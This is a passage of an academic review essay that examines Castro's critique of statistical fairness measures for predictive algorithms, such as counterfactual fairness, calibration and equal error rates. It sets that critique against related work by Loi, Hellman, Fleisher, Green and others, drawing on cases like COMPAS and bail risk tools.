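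Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, show that the way people enter the data can violate those assumptions. In the 1950s, most men who went to college would probably not have gone had they been born female, so the women who applied to law school are a poor guide to what the male applicants would have been like as women. They prove that with this kind of selection, a counterfactually fair predictor need not give equal group rates. They limit their proof to sex because they find its starting assumptions implausible for race, but SUNDIAL has the same structure. Race does not affect law knowledge, yet the two are correlated among the people the police bring in.

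SUNDIAL would flag a white defendant with both traits if one ever appeared, so one might blame the police and not the tool. Castro replies by supposing that the court could have adopted another tool, RADAR, which ignores law knowledge and detects kinds of mischievousness, including one that is equally common among the Black and white defendants the court sees. RADAR does not put Black defendants at the same disadvantage. Since the police behave the same way whichever tool the court uses, the court is responsible for the difference. Choosing SUNDIAL when RADAR is available is therefore unfair, even though the policing may be unfair too.

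How unfair the choice is depends on whether RADAR predicts as well as SUNDIAL, which Castro does not say. If it does, the court has no obvious excuse. If RADAR is much less accurate, the court might have to jail more harmless people of both races to spread the burden evenly. RADAR presumably satisfies counterfactual fairness too, so that measure gives the court no reason to prefer it. Silva would accept this, because he describes counterfactual fairness as a filter on the information that goes into predictions and says it was never meant to settle how to allocate resources.

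### Discrimination as a narrower idea

*How I Would have been Differently Treated* (Loi, Nappo and Viganò, 2023) cites Castro's article and defends part of the counterfactual approach. Loi, Nappo and Viganò propose that a process discriminates against someone only if the probability of their receiving the same treatment would have been different had they belonged to a different socially salient group. They call this difference "K-discrimination" and consider it necessary but not sufficient for wrongful discrimination.

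In one of Loi and colleagues' examples, a company brings in machines that only people at least 1.75 metres tall can operate, and many women lose their jobs. Had one of these women been a man, she would probably have been taller and kept her job, so the condition is met. In another example, set in an imaginary country, age alone affects reoffending, and a parole system that considers age favours one sex because the men and women there happen to differ in age. Changing a prisoner's sex would not change their age, so the condition is not met and this is not discrimination, though they allow that it may be unfair in some other way.

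They concede that the Spanish test is fair, but it is not a counterexample to their view, because they do not claim that all K-discrimination is wrongful. They think SUNDIAL is under-described and divide it into two cases. If racist policing keeps white people who know the law away from the tool, then race affects who gets flagged, and this may be wrongful discrimination. If the pattern is due to chance, it is not discrimination, although it could still be unfair.

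In the racist version, Loi and colleagues save their condition by applying it to the whole process, including the police, whereas Castro applies counterfactual fairness to the tool. But if the policing is racist, a Black defendant with legal knowledge might never have faced RADAR had he been white, so a process that ends with RADAR also K-discriminates. K-discrimination alone therefore can't explain why SUNDIAL is worse.

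Loi and colleagues say they do not mean to refute Castro, and strictly speaking they don't. He denies that counterfactual fairness is necessary or sufficient for fairness, while they make a claim about discrimination. But the two views are closer to conflict than this suggests, because "fair" in Castro's narrow sense is close to "not discriminatory". In the version of SUNDIAL where the pattern is due to chance, he would presumably still call the tool unfair in his sense, and they would deny that it discriminates.

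Their condition is open to dispute in any case. In one of their examples, a sexist German employer rejects an Italian man named Andrea because he takes him for a woman. Loi and colleagues say the employer wrongs Andrea but does not discriminate against him, since he is not a woman. Many people would call this discrimination. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects that race shapes so much of a person's life that it makes no sense to imagine changing it and nothing else. Loi and colleagues answer that they also change whatever race affects, such as a person's schooling, and hold only the structure of society fixed. They accept that this leaves out injustices we can see only by imagining a very different society, and would call those something other than discrimination.

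### Group ratios and individual chances

Loi also worked with Castro on a reply to the philosopher Sune Holm, who had tried to justify statistical measures of fairness with a theory by John Broome. According to Broome, fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Someone has a claim to a good when the reason to give it to them rests on a duty owed to them, for instance because they need it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a hospital can treat them equally only by giving it to neither, which would waste it. A lottery is the next best option because it gives them equal chances. Holm argued that if innocent defendants have equal claims to release, an algorithm with equal false positive rates gives them equal chances of it.

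Castro and Loi (2023), in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, object that a false positive rate is a ratio for a group, not the chance that any particular member will get a false positive. Most predictive algorithms give the same output for the same input, so once a defendant's details are entered, his chance of a false positive is practically either zero or one, while the rate for his group is usually somewhere in between.

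The objection also applies to tools that involve real chance, because people belong to several groups at once. Suppose there are 100 innocent people in each of four groups, and a tool wrongly flags 30 Black women, 10 Black men, 10 white women and 30 white men. The false positive rate is 20% for women, men, Black people and white people alike, but Black women face a rate of 30%, three times that of Black men. Castro and Loi conclude that equal group rates do not give individuals the equal chances that Broome's theory requires.

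### Castro's use of Broome

In *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* (*Journal of Applied Philosophy*, 2024), Castro tries to save Holm's idea by replacing group ratios with counterfactuals. He begins with the kidney lottery. If everything that happens is determined in advance, each patient's chance of winning was always zero or one. Castro argues that the lottery can still be fair as long as nobody lost for the wrong reason. For example, if the winner has friends at the hospital, but none of the losers would have won with friends there too, then friendship did not decide the outcome.

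Friendship is the wrong sort of reason for giving someone a kidney because it gives nobody a claim to one. Castro expects race and sex to be usually irrelevant to people's claims in the same way, and he suggests the test of Kusner and colleagues as one way to detect whether they influence a decision. In his law school example, a white man with an LSAT score of 150 and a grade average of 3.5 has a predicted first-year average of 3.8, above the cutoff of 3.7. An equally capable and conscientious Black woman would have had an LSAT score of 145 and a grade average of 3.0, and the school would have rejected her because her predicted average would have been 3.5. Castro assumes for simplicity that claims to a place depend only on capability and conscientiousness. On that assumption, the school has treated equal claims unequally.

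Claims can also differ in strength, and Holm's account covers only equal ones. In an ordinary lottery, we could give two tickets to anyone whose claim is twice as strong. For a tool that leaves nothing to chance, Castro instead uses *modal risk*, which is higher the more easily a bad outcome could have happened, meaning that it happens in more of the nearby possibilities. People with stronger claims should face a lower modal risk of mistakes. Criminal courts, for example, demand stronger proof than civil courts because an innocent person has a stronger claim not to go to prison than not to pay damages.

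Castro uses modal risk, or how easily a bad outcome could occur, to distinguish systems with the same accuracy. In a hypothetical fairer world, protected attributes do not affect LSAT scores, and errors in the scores are random. One school requires applicants to take the test three times and considers their two best scores. Another considers only how educated an applicant's parents are, and is equally accurate overall. A good applicant whom the first school rejects was unlucky and could easily have scored higher. If the second school rejects her, it would have done so in almost any nearby possibility, since her parents' education could not easily have been different. Castro thinks this is one reason to prefer the first school. Nobody can observe nearby possibilities, so he would still use group error rates, but only as evidence of how a system treats individuals.

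Castro builds on a measure he rejected two years earlier, but in 2024 he does not treat counterfactual fairness as a complete test. What counts as the wrong sort of influence now depends on people's claims, and he allows that race or sex could sometimes be relevant to them. This suggests a way to handle Internship, which he does not revisit. If the claim to the position depends on fluency, we should compare the applicant with an equally fluent person of another ethnicity, who would get the same result. To allow this comparison, Castro would have to change his definition of a counterpart, which still holds fixed only what protected attributes do not influence.

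SUNDIAL is a harder case. Knowing the law does not weaken anyone's claim to release, so it seems to be the wrong sort of influence, like having friends at the hospital. That would explain why SUNDIAL is unfair even though race does not affect its inputs. But a test score does not give anyone a claim to a place at law school either; it is only evidence of the ability that does. Any tool that relies on imperfect evidence, including RADAR, will sometimes treat people with equal claims differently because of features that have no bearing on those claims. Castro therefore needs a way to distinguish acceptable evidence from unacceptable influence, and Broome offers no general theory of claims that could provide one.

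## Castro's diagnosis and his alternative

Castro argues that all three measures fail because they test only for formal fairness, a concept he takes from the philosopher Brad Hooker. Formal fairness is the equal and impartial application of a rule, whatever its content. A school that expelled every left-handed pupil would be formally fair as long as it made no exceptions.

### The aim behind the rule

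In Castro's dog example, the classification rule is to call any dog in the short, heavy quadrant a French Bulldog. The aim behind it, which he calls the ultimate rule, is to "label French Bulldogs as French Bulldogs". According to Castro, the measures check whether using the classification rule leads to an unequal or partial application of the ultimate rule, but not whether anyone should be applying the ultimate rule at all. A system can therefore satisfy the measures and still be unfair because its aim is unfair.

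Castro's example is a town that wants to save resources by predicting which defendants will be rearrested if released, rather than which will reoffend. Because policing is uneven, black people in the town are arrested much more often than white people. Castro considers the tool's ultimate rule, to flag people who would be rearrested, unfair in itself, however evenly the tool applies it.

Suppose the town has 100 black and 100 white defendants, 30 people in each group would reoffend, and the police would catch 20 of the black reoffenders but only 10 of the white ones. A tool that predicted rearrest perfectly would label those 20 black and 10 white defendants high risk. It would make no errors, so it would satisfy both predictive equality and calibration. But the court would jail twice as many black defendants as white ones, even though the two groups would reoffend at the same rate.

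A defender of calibration could reply that the town should have tested the tool against reoffending. That test would reveal a problem, since 10 of the 80 black defendants labelled low risk would reoffend (12.5%), compared with 20 of the 90 white ones (22%). But the reason to care about reoffending rather than rearrest is moral, and calibration does not provide it. The town example therefore supports Castro's view of calibration better than ASTROLABE does.

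The example does not work as well against counterfactual fairness. Some of the black defendants whom the tool flags would not have been arrested if they had been white, so the tool's predictions about them would have been different. The tool would therefore count as unfair under this criterion, and for roughly the right reason.

The diagnosis also fits some of Castro's earlier cases badly. In Violent Offense Two, the system is unfair because it holds women to a stricter standard than men. That is a failure to apply the rule equally, not a problem with the court's aim of detaining dangerous people. Predictive equality misses this failure, so it is not even a reliable test of formal fairness. Predictive equality and calibration also can't both be exact tests of the same property, since an imperfect tool usually has to violate one of them. Castro himself wavers on this point, describing COMPAS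 as possibly "formally fair" while it perpetuates injustice, then referring in the next paragraph to "the violation of formal fairness ProPublica discovered".

Castro extends the diagnosis to a fourth measure, anti-classification, which forbids using protected attributes as inputs. He thinks it is much less plausible than the others. Other data can act as proxies for race, so a system can still discriminate without using race as an input. Leaving out sex can also make a tool less fair. Where women reoffend less often than men, a tool that doesn't account for sex will overestimate women's risk of reoffending.

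On Castro's diagnosis, both sides of the COMPAS dispute give incomplete arguments. Northpointe's appeal to calibration leaves open whether the tool has more false positives among black defendants because it reproduces the effects of uneven policing. ProPublica objects to the unequal false positive rates, but such rates are not always unfair, so it needs to explain why they are unfair here. Castro does think COMPAS is unfair, because it "places greater burdens on the worse off".

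As it stands, this reason is too broad. Almost any system of punishment in an unequal society burdens the worse off more, including one that punishes only the guilty. To single out COMPAS, Castro would have to say which of these burdens are unjustified, and that depends on the account of fairness he only sketches.

### Castro's proposal

Castro suggests that instead of using a formula, we ask about what the measures leave out: whether the system is sensitive to the needs of the worse off, whether it arbitrarily imposes unjustifiable burdens, and whether it reinforces and perpetuates an oppressive social practice.

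Castro still treats the measures as heuristics, or rough guides to where unfairness may lie. If a calibrated tool has unequal false positive rates, he takes this as evidence of an underlying inequality between the groups. If the tool also benefits the better-off group and burdens the worse-off one, he is seriously concerned, because using it may make the inequality worse.

The inference to unequal base rates is sound for a tool with two labels, such as ASTROLABE, but it can fail for a tool with many scores. In Hedden's example of the coins and rooms, the scores are calibrated and the false positive rates differ, yet the base rates are equal because half the people in each room get heads. The heuristic is also a roundabout way to find unequal base rates, because anyone who can calculate false positive rates already has the data to compare base rates directly. The false positive rates add information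 about who bears the burden of the tool's mistakes.

Castro admits that understanding fairness in this way will be "a large and messy undertaking". He expects people to work through it case by case, with help from moral and political philosophy, statistics and computer science. He sees no alternative, because asking whether and how we may pursue an ultimate rule is just asking whether and how to pursue an end. He calls this the central question of ethics.

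That may be true, but a court still has to set a threshold. Suppose ASTROLABE's court stopped detaining people labelled high risk. This would spare 40 black defendants and 10 white ones who would not have been rearrested, but it would also release 200 people who would be rearrested. Some of their victims would presumably be among the worse off as well. Castro's questions identify considerations on both sides but don't provide a way to weigh them.

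One could combine his questions with Long's formula for the detention bar. The bar would then be higher for people who are already badly off, if detention does them more damage. But someone would still have to put numbers on the harms of detention and release, and the formula would not help decide whether the court should be predicting rearrest at all.

### Error rates as evidence

To support treating the measures as heuristics, Castro cites the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who defends a similar claim in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. In her view, a difference in this ratio gives us reason to suspect unfairness, because the data may be biased or the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice. The difference does not itself make the tool unfair.

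The ratio of false positives to false negatives depends on the base rate as well as on how a court weighs the two errors, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The ratio seems important because it appears to show how a court values people. A court that accepts many false alarms to avoid one missed reoffender evidently thinks missed reoffenders are worse, and it should make this judgment in the same way for everyone. ASTROLABE's ratio is two to one among black defendants (40 false positives and 20 false negatives) and one to two among white defendants (10 and 20), even though its labels mean the same thing for both groups and nobody has set a lower threshold for either.

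Hellman gives calibration a smaller role than Castro does. She argues that calibration concerns what we should believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how we should act. Belief and action are hard to separate in practice. In Long's example, a judge uses a lower threshold for black defendants only because of a false belief about what their scores mean.

Her remedy is more concrete than anything in *Just Machines*. She wants designers to make tools more accurate, if necessary by using race to decide which other traits should count. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white people than for black people, and a tool given a defendant's race could adjust for this. She argues that American law is less of an obstacle to using race this way than designers assume.

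Will Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, forthcoming in the journal *Ergo*, develops the idea that fairness measures are heuristics into a full account. He argues that satisfying a measure is potential evidence that a system is fair, and violating it is potential evidence of unfairness. Counterexamples do not threaten this view, because evidence can be misleading. A suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, even though murderers can wear gloves and innocent people can have their weapons stolen.

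Fleisher says that to use a measure, we first work out which moral principles matter in the situation and what we know about its causes. We then ask what results a fair system would produce and compare them with the actual results. Suppose borrowers use a credit score to judge whether they can repay a loan. A fair score should mean the same thing for black and white borrowers, so miscalibration would be a warning sign. If we also know that repayment rates differ between the groups, we should expect unequal false positive rates even from a fair score, so that inequality isn't evidence about whether the score is fair.

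Fleisher judges COMPAS differently. He accepts that its calibration is some evidence of fairness, but thinks the unequal false positive rates outweigh it because they show who bears the burden of needless detention. This is hard to reconcile with what he says about credit. Rearrest rates in Broward County differ too, so we could expect a calibrated but imperfect tool to have unequal false positive rates there whether or not it was fair. He answers that the different rearrest rates result from injustice, and that a tool that perpetuates them compounds that injustice. But then the error rates are primarily evidence about American society and its courts, and are evidence about COMPAS only because of the part it plays in them.

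His account also explains why training a system to satisfy a measure can be a mistake. A designer could equalize COMPAS's false positive rates by raising the scores of all white defendants. This would remove the evidence of a problem without making Black defendants any better off. Fleisher calls this "news management", a term he takes from the philosopher David Lewis. In Castro's Violent Offense Two, the court similarly removes a disparity by jailing more women.

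### Changing what surrounds the decision

Ben Green's diagnosis in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) is close to Castro's but goes further. He uses "formal algorithmic fairness" to describe analysis limited to the moment of decision, which leaves out the conditions that lead up to it and the harm that follows. He wants to replace it with "substantive algorithmic fairness", which involves evaluating whether an algorithm would reduce social hierarchies in practice.

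The tool in Castro's town is unfair because it predicts arrests, which depend partly on the police. Green argues that even a tool that predicted crime perfectly would perpetuate racial inequity. In his view, past and present discrimination has created conditions that put black Americans at higher risk of committing crimes, apart from any bias in arrests. A perfect tool would therefore send more of them to jail, in effect punishing black communities for conditions that others imposed on them. If he is right, correcting for biased policing, as Castro's SEXTANT does, is not enough.

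Green recommends reforms that reduce the inequalities feeding into a decision and reforms that reduce the harm to people who receive an unfavourable one. In university admissions, for example, a government could distribute school funding more equally and create more ways to live comfortably without a degree. Castro's cases illustrate the second kind of reform, though he does not use them for this purpose. A high-risk label leads to a counselling voucher in Violent Offense and to jail in Violent Offense Two, and unequal errors matter much less when the result is a voucher.

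Green accepts that these reforms do not refute the impossibility theorems, but he expects them to bring the base rates closer together or make the conflict less harmful. This makes his approach more useful to a legislature than Castro's three questions. But a judge who has to decide on bail tomorrow cannot change school funding and still needs a threshold.

### Choosing a measure for a context

The preprint of *Just Machines* refers to a paper by Castro, David O'Brien and Ben Schwan that was then under review. PhilArchive lists the reference as *Egalitarian Machine Learning*, published in *Res Publica* in 2023. That paper is more favorable to the measures and supplies some of the structure that Castro's sketch lacks.

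Castro, O'Brien and Schwan describe a three-level justification for fairness measures. Fundamental moral principles, such as maximizing welfare, are at the bottom. Together with the facts of a situation, they determine which mid-level egalitarian principle applies, such as giving everyone an equal chance of some good. A fairness measure is then appropriate if its results match what the mid-level principle implies closely enough. People who disagree about fundamental principles may still agree on a measure, and when they disagree about a measure, the three levels help them find the source of the dispute.

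In their example Jobs 2, an employer gives all applicants the same aptitude test. Other employers discriminate against a minority group, which leaves many of its qualified members still looking for work.

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 150 |
| Qualified | 190 | 55 |
| Qualified, and predicted to be | 180 | 45 |
| Share of qualified applicants whom the test identifies | 95% | 82% |
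| Share of "qualified" predictions that are correct | 90% | 90% |
| Share of "not qualified" predictions that are correct | 90% | 90% |

The test is calibrated but violates equalized odds, just as ASTROLABE does. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan still consider it fair, partly because the disparity benefits a disadvantaged group and reduces an existing inequality. But they think pursuing calibration at the expense of equalized odds is unfair in the case of COMPAS. So two systems with the same statistical pattern can differ in fairness because of who gains and who loses, which is the point of Castro's remark about burdening the worse off.

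The joint paper is in tension with *Just Machines*, where Castro uses single cases to reject each measure. The joint paper warns that a counterexample to a measure may apply only in a narrow range of cases, and that a measure that fails in one setting may work well in another. The two publications are strictly consistent, since in *Just Machines* Castro denies only that a measure is *always* required or always enough. But then his case about counselling vouchers leaves open whether equal false positive rates are the right standard for jail, and ProPublica did not need a standard for vouchers. Castro did not simply change his mind between the two publications, because *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, a 2021 conference poster of an early version of the joint paper, already expresses confidence in "a kind of pluralism about fairness measures".

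The other tension concerns counterfactual fairness, which Castro, O'Brien and Schwan pair with *substantive* equality of opportunity. Substantive equality requires that everyone have a sufficient opportunity to develop the qualifications for a position, as well as a fair assessment once they apply. They see a natural fit because counterfactual fairness rules out qualifications that race or sex has influenced. A law school that applied the same grade requirement to everyone would pass a merely formal test, even if racism had lowered some applicants' grades. It would fail counterfactual fairness, so it is hard to see how counterfactual fairness could track only formal fairness, as *Just Machines* says it does.

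They do not think counterfactual fairness matches substantive equality of opportunity perfectly. Suppose a law school admits applicants who have taken a pre-law course, but only one of two racially integrated local colleges offered it. Race did not affect who took the course, so the policy is counterfactually fair, but students at the other college never had the opportunity to take it. Conversely, the Spanish test from *Just Machines* violates counterfactual fairness but satisfies substantive equality of opportunity, because everyone had a chance to learn Spanish.

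Fleisher classes this paper as a form of contextualism, the view that different measures are necessary for fairness in different contexts, as he does Castro and Loi's reply to Holm. He objects that contextualists multiply kinds of fairness to rescue the measures, when they should have independent moral reasons for it. He also thinks counterexamples can arise within a context. Suppose a school gives money to pupils who would otherwise drop out, and equal false positive rates seem to be the right standard. If the school decides to favour black pupils to redress past injustice, more of them will receive money they did not need. The false positive rates will differ, but Fleisher considers the scheme fair.

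A contextualist could answer that the school's new aim has changed the context. Fleisher replies that such fine distinctions would make the view even more ad hoc. His example also assumes that affirmative action is fair, which many people dispute.

The objection does not fit Castro, O'Brien and Schwan very well. They ask only that a measure approximate a principle well enough in a given context, and they argue that no measure they discuss is generally necessary or sufficient even for the principle it is paired with. That is close to Fleisher's own position. But the joint paper still leaves a court without a decision, because it deliberately does not say which egalitarian principle is correct.

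### Reception

In November 2025, PhilArchive listed only five works that cite *Just Machines*. Two are the articles by Grant and by Loi, Nappo and Viganò. The others are a reply to Hedden by Søgaard, Kappel and Grünbaum; an article by Thomas Grote on machine learning in healthcare; and *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), a book Castro wrote with Alan Rubel and Adam Pham.

The list omits Fleisher, who quotes both Violent Offense cases. He uses them to illustrate a general method for constructing counterexamples, which is to keep the statistics of a familiar case but change whether being flagged helps or harms people. As of June 2026, the bibliography of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on algorithmic fairness includes Hellman, Hedden, Long and Grant but nothing by Castro.
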